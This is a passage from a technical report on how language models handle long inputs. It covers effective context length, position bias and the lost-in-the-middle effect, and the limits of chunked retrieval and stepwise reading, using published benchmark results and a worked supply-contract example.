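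Du and colleagues also tested three larger commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only with blank space and without the recitation test. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 3.1 in programming, 1.0 on the knowledge questions and nothing on the sums. Gemini gained 6.2 points in mathematics. Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the knowledge questions, well below the 25% that guessing would give, so it may have stopped answering in the required form. Each experiment was run only once. The evidence that length alone does harm is strong for the two small models and much weaker for the large ones.

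If length itself lowers accuracy, a model should do better when it first copies out the evidence and then answers from the copy alone. When the original input included 26,250 tokens of essays, this procedure raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, so a few points of the gain probably have nothing to do with length.

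Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which were then new. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly, but it published its code so others can check the results.

Chroma's main experiments hid a sentence with the answer in a collection of essays or research papers and varied only the amount of surrounding text. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding a sentence that almost answered the question, such as a professor's advice when the question was about a classmate's, lowered accuracy further. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences. Tests that pad their inputs with disconnected fragments may therefore understate the difficulty of a real, coherent document.

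In a more realistic test, Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations, giving them either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or just the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often replied that the information was missing when it was in the input. Chroma prepared the short version from human labels and manual corrections. Retrieval software would miss some of the relevant passages, so the gap overstates the improvement a customer could expect from it.

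### Effective context length

The definition of effective context length from the first section translates into a formula. If A(L) is the accuracy at length L and t is the required accuracy, or threshold, then

effective context length = the largest L for which A(L) ≥ t

The result depends on the model's settings as well as on the task and the threshold, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A figure such as "64,000 tokens" therefore means little unless all three are reported.

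Two well-known benchmarks use different thresholds. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) requires an average of at least 85.6% across 13 synthetic tasks, which is the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi) requires 85% of the model's own score on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens. The table applies several thresholds to RULER's published scores, which go up to 128,000 tokens. The last column follows NoLiMa's rule, but uses the score at 4,000 tokens as the baseline.

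| Model | Stated window | 80% | 85.6% | 90% | 85% of own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128K | 128K | 64K | 32K | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 64K | 32K | 64K |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 64K | 32K | 16K | 64K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 4K | under 4K | under 4K | 16K |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% cuts GPT-4's effective context length from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. LWM does not reach RULER's threshold even at 4,000 tokens, but it keeps 85% of its own baseline score up to 16,000. A fixed threshold is more useful to a hospital that needs a certain accuracy, but a researcher who wants to know how much length lowers a model's accuracy will learn more from a relative one.

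The task can matter even more. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa but only from 86.4% to 77.0% on an ordinary question-answering task. If the threshold is 85% of the score at 4,000 tokens, the model's effective context length is 8,000 tokens on NoLiMa and 32,000 on question answering. For the still smaller Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives 4,000 and 32,000.

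Evaluators usually test only a few lengths, so they can't say exactly where accuracy crosses the threshold. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the tested lengths just before and just after the crossing. In its test, which required models to follow a value through six steps, Qwen3-8B's accuracy had declined by the time inputs reached 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B remained correct up to 28,000 tokens, the longest input tested, so their limits are unknown. With 30 trials per length, even a perfect result is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

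*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends starting with the minimum material needed for a task, adding text in controlled steps, and running each length several times. Evaluators can use this method to measure effective context length on their own documents. For the supply agreement from the first section, they could begin with only clause 14 and Schedule 6, then add the other clauses until the model receives the whole contract.

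### Correcting for ability on short inputs

A model can score well on a long-document benchmark simply because it is good at the underlying task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, correct for this by measuring each model's accuracy on short inputs first. They take the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens as the model's base ability, and then calculate a LongScore for each greater length:

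LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) / base ability

They build each input by mixing one article that contains the answer with others from similar sources until the text reaches the desired length. They remove questions that a model can answer without any document, because the model would get those right however long the text was. Two of their four main models compare as follows, averaged over eight tasks and lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

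| Model | Base ability | Average on long inputs | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |

Of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B ranks first on the ordinary average but last on LongScore, while Llama-3.1-8B ranks third on the average and first on LongScore. A developer studying how to extend a model's context would learn more from Llama, but a user with long documents would be better off with Qwen, which answered better on them overall. LongScore is also a poor guide for weak models. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 30% can fall only to about 25%, the level of guessing, so it loses at most a sixth of its score however badly it handles long text. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that the measure fluctuates when base ability is low.

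The added articles lengthen the input and can also distract the model, so a LongScore measures both effects together. Du and colleagues' blank-space test separates the two effects better, but its inputs are less like real documents.

### Where current models stand

The best-known figures on this subject are now old. In RULER, Hsieh and colleagues found in 2024 that only half of the models with a stated window of at least 32,000 tokens met the benchmark's performance threshold at that length. NoLiMa made the search harder with questions that share few words with the evidence. For example, a model might have to work out that a character has been to Helsinki from a sentence saying she lives next to the Kiasma museum. Modarressi reported that GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and that 11 other models lost more than half of their short-input scores. The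 Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* reported that GPT-4o had the longest effective context length in the test, at only 8,000 tokens.

By the end of 2025, the strongest models could reliably solve search tasks from RULER with more than a million tokens of input, according to *Recursive Language Models* (2025). They still struggled at far shorter lengths on Oolong, where the answer depends on almost every line.

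In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the length constant and varied the difficulty. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models lists of random words, about 128,000 tokens long. In one task, the model had to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The commercial models did quite well on several basic versions. Accuracy fell sharply when Jain and Velingker made the tasks harder, for example by adding sequences with just two words out of order.

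In another task, models had to find all the sequences in a list that met a condition instead of any one of them. Only one sequence met it, so the right answer was the same, but most models did much worse, apparently because they now had to rule out the rest of the list. Opus improved. A high effective context length on a search test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would count the loss-making subsidiaries in an annual report, since that requires checking every entry.

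## Position bias and the lost-in-the-middle effect

Adding text to an input can change where the evidence sits as well as how long the input is. Du and colleagues put the evidence first and the question last, so each page of essays they added also moved the evidence further from the question. A model may answer better when the evidence is in some parts of the input than in others, even if the length and wording stay the same. Researchers call this position bias.

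Position bias can distort comparisons between models, because evidence tends to appear in the same places in documents of the same kind. In a contract, questions about defined terms mostly test how well a model uses the first pages, while questions about prices and deadlines may depend on the schedules at the end.

To measure the bias, an evaluator asks the same questions several times and moves only the evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, take the largest difference in accuracy between any two placements:

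position gap = highest accuracy at any placement − lowest accuracy at any placement

A model that used every part of its input equally well would have a gap close to zero.

### The original experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues published the best-known measurements in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each with a Wikipedia passage of at most 100 tokens that contained the answer. They then placed this passage at different positions in a list of other passages that a search program had rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer.

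The table shows percent accuracy by the position of the passage containing the answer, in inputs of 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens). The last two columns show the no-document baseline and accuracy when the model received only that passage.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No documents | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
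| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, high when the relevant information is at the start or end of the input and low when it is in the middle, with a position gap of 22 points. LongChat's gap is 16 points, but its accuracy is higher mainly when the information is at the start. The gaps for Claude and MPT are 4 to 5 points.

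GPT-3.5 did worse with the right passage in 10th or 15th place than with no passages. This may be because it was instructed to use only the search results, so it may have left out an answer it would have given without them or taken a wrong one from another passage. The other three models scored at least 7 points above their no-document baselines wherever the right passage was placed.

For Claude and MPT, adding other passages lowered scores much more than changing the position of the right one. Claude scored 76.1% with the right passage alone and at most 60.1% with 19 others around it, a drop of 16 points at the best placement. Moving the right passage to the worst placement lowered the score by only another 4 points.

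The position of the evidence also changed which model scored higher. LongChat beat Claude by almost 9 points when the evidence came first and lost by 5 when it came last. A benchmark with most of its evidence in one place could therefore rank either model higher, depending on where that place is.

Liu and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they replaced the relevant-looking passages with random ones, all models improved, but position still mattered. Shuffling the other passages, and telling the model they were shuffled, did not remove the U-shaped accuracy curve. A version of GPT-3.5 with four times the context window gave nearly identical results on inputs that fitted both versions, so a larger window did not make the model better at using the middle.

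"Lost in the Middle" also tests a simpler task, in which the model must find a random identifier in a list and return the one paired with it. Claude did this almost perfectly with up to 300 pairs. GPT-3.5 and MPT did worst when the right pair was in the middle, and the larger-window GPT-3.5 fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst placement. Putting the request both before and after the list raised that model's accuracy to 100%. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions, so it helps with exact lookup but not with reading in general.

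### Two explanations for the U

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a step called causal attention lets every token take in information from itself and earlier tokens, but not later ones. A residual connection then adds the result to what the token already carried. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so a passage can affect the answer only if its information reaches that token.

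*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows mathematically that this design favours both ends of the input before any training. In an untrained model, each token draws about equally on itself and every earlier token, so with four tokens and one layer of attention, the last token takes a quarter of its information from each.

In a second layer, the last token again averages over all four tokens, but the later ones already contain some of the first. The first token's share rises to 52%, and the others contribute 27%, 15% and 6%. Residual connections counteract this by letting the last token keep some of its own content. If each layer keeps half of the token's content and takes the other half from attention, the shares become 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%, so the first and last tokens outweigh the middle two.

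For a long text and H layers of attention without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 at the start, 1 at the end) is:

influence = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two layers, it falls from 2.3 a tenth of the way through the text to 0.7 halfway and 0.1 at nine-tenths. The residual connections add a spike at the very end.

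Chowdhury then measured how strongly each token affected the output of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, when its weights were still random. The curve of influence by position matched the theory almost perfectly. Removing position encoding, which gives the model information about token order, hardly changed the curve. In the trained version, the most influential positions had about 1,000 times the influence of the least influential, up from about 100 times before training.

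However, Chowdhury acknowledges that influence is not the same as accuracy. In the theory, the spike also occurs only at the last token, which is normally part of the question or instructions rather than a document. Training seems to spread the spike over the last 10–15% of the text, so the untrained design alone can't explain why a model does well with the last passage.

In another paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute the U-shaped pattern to the tasks a model learns in training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly, usually starting with the first word. Models that had to recall only the last few words did better on those nearest the end. When two versions of GPT-2 had to learn both tasks, their recall of the whole list became U-shaped.

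Salvatore and colleagues attribute this bias to ordinary training text, in which the next word often depends on the last few sentences but sometimes on something much earlier. They think the model's design also contributes. When they disrupted the layers that attended unusually strongly to the first token, the advantage for items at the start of the list disappeared. T5, whose tokens can draw on later text as well as earlier text, showed no preference for the start.

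The two accounts conflict over how much training can change. Chowdhury describes the U-shaped curve as structurally inevitable and not overcome by standard training, although better training might overcome it. But the models that learned only to recall whole lists had the same causal design and made almost no errors in the middle, so the design alone does not make a model lose information there, at least for short lists.

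*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained the small model Mistral-7B on questions whose answers depended on short segments, about 128 tokens long, located anywhere in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. This largely removed the model's difficulty using information in the middle of long texts.

Liu and colleagues also found that the smallest Llama 2 model was biased towards only the end of the input, while the two larger ones were biased towards both ends. All three use causal attention, so the design alone cannot explain this difference either. Most plausibly, the design gives models a tendency towards the U-shaped pattern, and their size and training determine how much of it appears in their answers.

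Researchers also disagree about the role of position encoding. Chowdhury argues that attempts to fix the lost-in-the-middle effect by changing the encoding miss its real cause. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, find that encodings that favour recent tokens strengthen the advantage of text at the end. Their theory uses measurements from trained models, whereas Chowdhury's claim that encoding is irrelevant holds for untrained ones, so both findings can be right. The result from trained models is more relevant to anyone who uses a finished model.

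None of these theories can replace testing the model itself. If the tendency depends on training, two models with the same design and context window may have quite different position gaps.

### When the input nears the window limit

The U does not appear at every length. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because some had filled only a small part of the window. They therefore measured length relative to the window:

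relative length = input tokens / context window

One study tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each input contained a few statements, such as who was younger than whom, at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. One question asked for a stated fact, and another required the model to combine facts. The advantage of the beginning was accuracy there minus accuracy in the middle, and the advantage of the end was calculated the same way. The lost-in-the-middle effect is present only if both advantages are positive.

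The effect was strongest when the input filled at most half the window. With longer inputs, the beginning lost its advantage and in some cases became the worst place for evidence, while accuracy at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best with evidence at the end, less well in the middle, and worst at the beginning. A smaller test with real questions and whole Wikipedia pages gave similar results.

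*HELMET* (2024), a benchmark that placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also found that models generally favoured text near the end of the input. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than with facts at the start.

For a single model, absolute length and relative length (the share of the context window that the input fills) rise together, so only comparisons between models can separate them. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B are the same size, but half the window is 4,000 tokens for the first and 64,000 for the second. The advantage of the beginning faded in both. If relative length is what matters, the opening definitions of a 100,000-token contract would be at a disadvantage in a 128,000-token window, but perhaps not in a million-token window. Veseli and colleagues did not test windows that large.

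Qwen2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the matching question about a stated fact right, compared with 38% when it got that question wrong. Across the models, accuracy on reasoning questions also depended much less on position once the model had found the fact. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come from failing to find the evidence, although the questions on which a model found the fact may also have been somewhat easier.

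### Two results from 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage experiment in 2026 with newer models and 500 questions in each of four languages. The position gaps, in percentage points, were much smaller than in 2023.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
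| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These models answered without writing out their reasoning first. When Li and colleagues switched reasoning on for two DeepSeek models, accuracy varied even less with position, and they describe reasoning models as nearly immune to position bias. They examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two-thirds of them, the model got better at resolving conflicts between passages or at recognising the relevant one.

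GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about ten questions out of 500 and may be chance. Any change to an input can flip a few answers, and the formula always uses the best and worst of the five placements. A model with no position bias would still have an average position gap of about 2.3 points on 500 questions if 10% of its answers changed at random between any two placements, from right to wrong or the reverse.

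Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported a much less reassuring result a few months earlier in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. They gave nine models a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The rest of the input was unrelated prose, other mathematics problems with worked solutions, or other problems without solutions. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the 64,000-token input. A dash means there is no published result.

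| Model | Unrelated prose | Solved problems | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −32 | −94 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | +2 | −88 | −94 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −14 | −34 | −48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −2 | 0 | −22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −2 | −6 | −36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | – | −32 | −54 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | +2 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | −4 | −18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | +2 | −34 |

Each score rests on only 50 problems, so small differences mean little. When Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepSeek-V3.2's test among unsolved problems with a different random sample, its accuracy in the middle rose from 76% to 90%. But chance can't explain MiMo-v2-Flash's fall from 96% to 8% among solved problems.

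To check that the models could still solve the problems, Zhang and colleagues left each problem in the middle and put a second copy at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Repeating the problem in the middle instead helped less. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 4%, while MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22% to 70%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored accuracy for two of the four models they tested, and the other two remained 10 to 12 points short.

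When the target problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the wrong answers from the first five models in the table matched the answer to another problem in the input, compared with 22% when the target was at the end. In the 8,000-token inputs with solved problems, all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last problem before the end, apparently because the model had solved that problem instead of the target.

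The two studies are easier to reconcile because Li and colleagues moved a passage and kept the question at the end, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved the question itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model first had to recognise which of many similar problems it was supposed to solve. They acknowledge that when the surrounding problems are unsolved, their results may reflect confusion between similar items more than sensitivity to position.

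The surrounding text seems to matter more than length. MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 56 points at only 8,000 tokens when the surrounding text was unsolved problems, while three of the five models tested with unrelated prose lost almost nothing at 64,000. Li and colleagues filled their inputs with random passages, which are easier to tell apart from the right one. Longer inputs still hurt some models. With solved problems as the surrounding text, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000.

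Reasoning does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 2.7 points in the English test without reasoning, but with reasoning it lost 16 to 32 points when the problem it had to solve was placed among other unsolved problems. The claim that reasoning models are nearly immune therefore holds for the two DeepSeek models tested when they look for a fact among random passages, but it should not be extended to every long input.

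In most document evaluations, the question comes after the document, as it does in Li and colleagues' test. A large model probably has little position bias when it looks for one clear fact in a few thousand tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results are a better guide for a request buried in a long email thread. The effect they found may also occur in documents full of similar entries, such as an annual report with the same table for each of 80 subsidiaries, but mathematics problems are not enough to estimate its size there. Neither study included a Claude or Gemini model, and OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.2.

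### Evidence in several places

Most of these experiments put all the evidence in one place. In the supply agreement from the first section, the model needs both clause 14 and Schedule 6, which are almost 200 pages apart. Even a model that could find each passage separately might fail to connect them.

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongPiBench, a benchmark that tests how the position and spacing of evidence affect models. Most of the three commercial and six open models tested were fairly robust when only the position of the evidence changed, but the spacing between several pieces of evidence still noticeably affected their performance. A model that handles single passages about equally well wherever they appear may therefore still fail to combine two distant clauses.

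An evaluator can test the effect of the passages' position separately from the effect of the distance between them. Placing the two passages side by side and moving them together through the input measures the effect of position. Keeping one passage fixed and moving the other changes the distance, but also the position of the passage that moves, so the evaluator has to compare the result with the first test. For the agreement, this would show whether a model gives the wrong notice period because it overlooks the schedule or because it fails to link the schedule to clause 14.

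Evaluators should also roughly match the length of the evidence to that of the passages that matter in their own documents. Liu and colleagues moved passages of up to 100 tokens, while Veseli and colleagues moved whole pages in their Wikipedia test. A page on the right subject gives a model many more clues than one line in a table, so a test that moves pages may underestimate how often the model would miss a single number.

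### Testing position properly

Existing benchmarks rarely show how the position of relevant text affects a model's performance. Zhang and colleagues examined 11 of them and found that six, including LongBench and 100-LongBench, neither control nor report where the relevant text appears. They also checked the main result tables that four Chinese developers published with their latest models, and none included any of seven well-known long-context tests.

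To measure position bias, the evaluator has to place the same evidence at different points in the document and ask the same question each time. Sorting existing questions by the page on which their evidence appears isn't enough, because questions about different parts of a document may differ in difficulty.

To test for position bias with separate items, such as letters or search results, an evaluator only needs to change their order. A contract is harder to rearrange because moving a clause can break the numbering and separate the clause from the definitions it relies on. The evaluator can instead move the whole contract within the input. For example, if a 40,000-token contract is part of a 120,000-token input, the other 80,000 tokens can all come after it, be split evenly before and after it, or all come before it. This changes the contract's position while keeping its text and the total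 length the same.

If the added text consists of other contracts, the question must name the contract it is about, or several answers may be correct. The question should also stay at the end in every version. Otherwise the test mixes the effect of moving the evidence with the effect of moving the question, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Before testing position, the evaluator should ask each question with no document and then with only the evidence. Questions the model can answer from memory will hide position bias, and questions it can't answer even from the evidence alone are no use for measuring it. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator should also vary the order of the options. On Chinese questions without any documents, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 20.8 points depending on which of the four options was correct.

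The evaluator should test at least three placements, and preferably five. Because the bias can change as the window fills, the evaluator should also test more than one input length, including the longest expected in use. With too few questions, random variation can look like position bias. In the earlier example of a model with no bias and 10% random changes, testing five placements would produce an average gap of about 7 points between the best and worst placements on 50 questions, three times the gap on 500. One remedy is to use half the questions to find the best and worst placements and the other half to measure the gap between them.

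Published results should give the accuracy at every placement, because readers can't tell from the gap alone where to put important text. If the results show that a model does poorly when the key document is at the beginning, for example, a developer can move it to the end.

### Why a weak middle is no reason to cut it

Removing the middle of a model's input can lower its accuracy even if the model uses that part badly. MPT scored 52.2% with the evidence in the middle and 31.5% without any documents. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher with no passages than with the right one in the middle, but the questions were about public facts, and it could answer more than half of them from memory. A model can answer far less from memory when the questions are about a private contract or patient record.

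Suppose a third of the questions about a set of private contracts depend on evidence in the middle. The model answers 55% of these correctly and 75% of the others, so it scores about 68% overall. If the developer cuts the middle and the model can then guess only 5% of the affected questions correctly, the score falls to about 52%. The shorter input might help with the remaining questions, but the model would have to answer all of them correctly to get back to 68%. Arjmandi's blind cuts, which removed the middle, lowered scores sharply for the same reason. Moving important passages towards the end, where the order of the text allows it, addresses the weakness while keeping the evidence.

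## Chunking, retrieval and reading in steps

Retrieval and stepwise reading can handle documents far larger than the context window without permanently discarding any text. But a search program, or the model itself, then selects the text for the final call.

### One question through a retrieval system

One question about the 300-page supply agreement from the first section is how many days' notice the buyer must give to end it without cause. The agreement comes to about 200,000 tokens at Google's rate of 1,500 pages per million tokens.

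First, a program splits the agreement into 400 chunks of 500 tokens each. Suppose Schedule 6 is a table with one column for the buyer's notice period and another for the supplier's. If a cut falls just below the header row, one chunk contains the column names and the next contains "90" and "180", with nothing to show which figure applies to the buyer. Splitting can also separate a definition from the clauses that depend on it. Clause 1 may define "days" as working days but end up in a different chunk from the notice period. Developers often let neighbouring chunks overlap by a few dozen tokens, which keeps a sentence at a cut intact but doesn't help when a definition is a hundred pages away. A splitter that follows clause numbers and table borders avoids some of these cuts.

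Next, the system builds an index. A keyword index records which words each chunk contains. BM25, a standard formula for ranking chunks, scores each chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the chunk's length. Alternatively, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the question's list with each chunk's, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more their directions differ.

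Either index can miss Schedule 6. The table may not contain the words "end" or "cause", so BM25 has little to match, and a row of bare numbers gives an embedding model little meaning to compare.

The system then ranks all 400 chunks and passes the top k to the model. With k = 5, the model receives 2,500 tokens, just over 1% of the agreement. Clause 9, which sets 30 days' notice for objecting to a price increase, may well rank first, and clause 14 second. If Schedule 6 ranks sixth, the model never receives it, as if the system had cut off the end of the agreement. A larger k would help with this question but would add irrelevant chunks to the input for every other question.

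The more text there is to search, the more chunks compete for the k places. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, asked 500 questions about the files of a fictional company. They kept the questions and the relevant documents fixed and added other documents, growing the collection from 1,144 documents (1.7 million tokens) to 511,959 (601 million). Qwen3.6-27B always answered from the top five chunks. Its score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 out of 100 with BM25 keyword search, and from 58.1 to 29.9 with an embedding index. Keyword search did clearly better, but the embedding model was small, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

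### What embedding models leave out

An embedding model has its own input limit, often much lower than that of the model that answers the question. If a chunk exceeds the limit, some software embeds only the beginning but stores the whole chunk. A search for something later in the chunk is then unlikely to return it, because the embedding reflects only the beginning. The index still looks complete, and the answering model receives the whole chunk if the search does return it.

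*Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to disclose such cuts. It compares models that embed images and captions, and reports the share of captions that exceed each model's limit, counted with that model's own tokenizer. The table shows some of its figures. In the detail test, the model must pick the right caption for a cropped picture from two to four captions that differ in a single detail. Random guessing would be right 36.0% of the time.

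| Model | Limit in tokens | Long image descriptions cut | Detail captions cut | Accuracy on detail test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-L | 32 | 100% | 100% | 36.6% |
| TIPSv2-L | 64 | 99.4% | 70.5% | 54.3% |
| SigLIP2-So400m | 64 | 98.7% | 33.2% | 59.4% |
| C-RADIOv4-So400m | 64 | 96.8% | 7.4% | 57.6% |
| PE-Core-G | 72 | 97.0% | 11.4% | 60.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 61.8% |

PE-Core-L had to cut every caption, which may be why it appears unable to see the details. When the cut removes the words that differ, the captions become identical and the evaluation picks one at random. Without the column of cut captions, a reader would probably blame the model's vision. Reporting only the token limit would not have shown the problem, since three models with the same limit of 64 tokens cut between 7.4% and 70.5% of the captions. They split text differently, and C-RADIOv4 also removes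 punctuation first.

The published table doesn't show how much of each text was lost. TIPSv2-L truncated almost every long description but still matched descriptions and images correctly 79% of the time, so the first 64 tokens were often enough to find the match. Captions are far shorter than contracts, but a developer could produce the same kind of table for the chunks of any document collection.

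Even text within an embedding model's input limit may have little influence on the embedding. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested mGTE and jina-v3, two embedding models that accept up to 8,192 tokens. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens into one document, in every possible order, and measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole document and that of each article on its own. These are the averages for documents of three articles.

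| Embedding model | Language | 1st article | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE | English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE | German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-v3 | English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3 | German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The embedding of a German document mostly reflects its first article. mGTE takes its embedding from a special token at the start of the text, and Schuhmacher and colleagues found that this token draws most heavily on the first 128 or so tokens after it. Spreading the token's attention evenly over the text reduced the bias toward the start without retraining. However, jina-v3 averages over all tokens and is also biased, so the special token's attention can only be part of the explanation.

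They did not test how much the bias harms search, and a contract is more uniform than three articles on unrelated subjects. Still, the result is a reason to keep chunks short, but shorter chunks separate more clauses from their definitions.

### Evidence recall

To judge the search separately from the answer, an evaluator can measure evidence recall:

evidence recall = evidence passages retrieved / evidence passages needed

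A search that returns clause 14 but not Schedule 6 has a recall of one half for the notice question. Researchers usually report average recall over all questions, which can be much higher than evidence coverage because coverage counts only the questions for which the search found everything.

The formula for evidence that survives a cut has a counterpart for searches. If a question needs m passages, and the search finds each one independently with probability r, then

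probability that all are present = r^m

With r = 0.9 and m = 5, this is 0.9^5 = 0.59. A search that finds 90% of passages therefore misses some of the evidence for 41% of questions that need five passages. The figure is 19% for questions that need two passages and 65% for those that need ten.

Independence often fails, and the true figure can then be higher or lower. It is higher if the passages are close together, since one chunk may contain several of them, or if some questions are easier to search for than others. For example, if r is 1 for half the questions and 0.8 for the rest, the average is still 0.9, but the search finds all five passages for (1 + 0.8^5) / 2 = 66% of questions.

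The chance of retrieving every needed passage is lower when retrieving one leaves less room for the others. If a question needs six passages from six different chunks and k is 5, the search can never return them all. If each of five passages has a 90% chance of being retrieved, all five will be retrieved between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on how the misses overlap. The rate is 90% if the search always misses all five together, and 50% if it never misses more than one at a time.

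The search may also be much more likely to find some passages than others. Clause 14 is easier to find than the schedule because its wording is closer to the notice question. If the search finds the clause 95% of the time and the schedule 40% of the time, and the two are independent, it finds both for 38% of such questions. Squaring the average recall of 67.5% would overestimate this at 46%.

Recall also depends on whether it counts documents or chunks. Wang and colleagues count whole documents, so a search can count as successful even if the chunk it returns lacks the sentence that answers the question. In their smallest collection, BM25 had a document recall of 90.3% and the model scored 74.7. An agent that searched the files itself had a lower recall, 86.4%, but scored 77.4. The higher score may be due to chance, or to the agent's ability to read past the passage it found first.

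### Three ways of reading in steps

Stepwise reading avoids the ranking problem by having a model read the whole text. In *Recursive Language Models*, the instructions to the model include short programs that do this in several ways.

The model can carry notes forward and revise them after each chunk. Suppose a system reads the supply agreement in 20 chunks, with clause 14 in the 7th and Schedule 6 in the 20th. The model has to carry the note "notice period is in Schedule 6" through the 12 chunks in between. If each revision keeps the note with probability 0.95, the note reaches the last chunk 54% of the time (0.95^12). If the schedule came first, the model would have to write down its table before knowing why it mattered.

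Alternatively, the system can put the question to each chunk separately, or summarise each chunk, and then combine the results. The calls can run at the same time, and the system doesn't have to preserve information through a long series of revised notes. But each call includes only one chunk. One call includes the statement that the notice is in Schedule 6, and another includes a table of numbers without the clause that explains them. The example program also tells the model to answer only if it is confident, so both calls might return nothing.

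The third way is to let the model decide what to read. An agent gets the question and the name of a file, and uses tools to search for words and display passages. If clause 14 refers to "Schedule 6", the agent can search for that next, which a single search can't do. In a recursive system, the main model writes a program that cuts up the text and calls a model on each piece, and these calls may make further calls.

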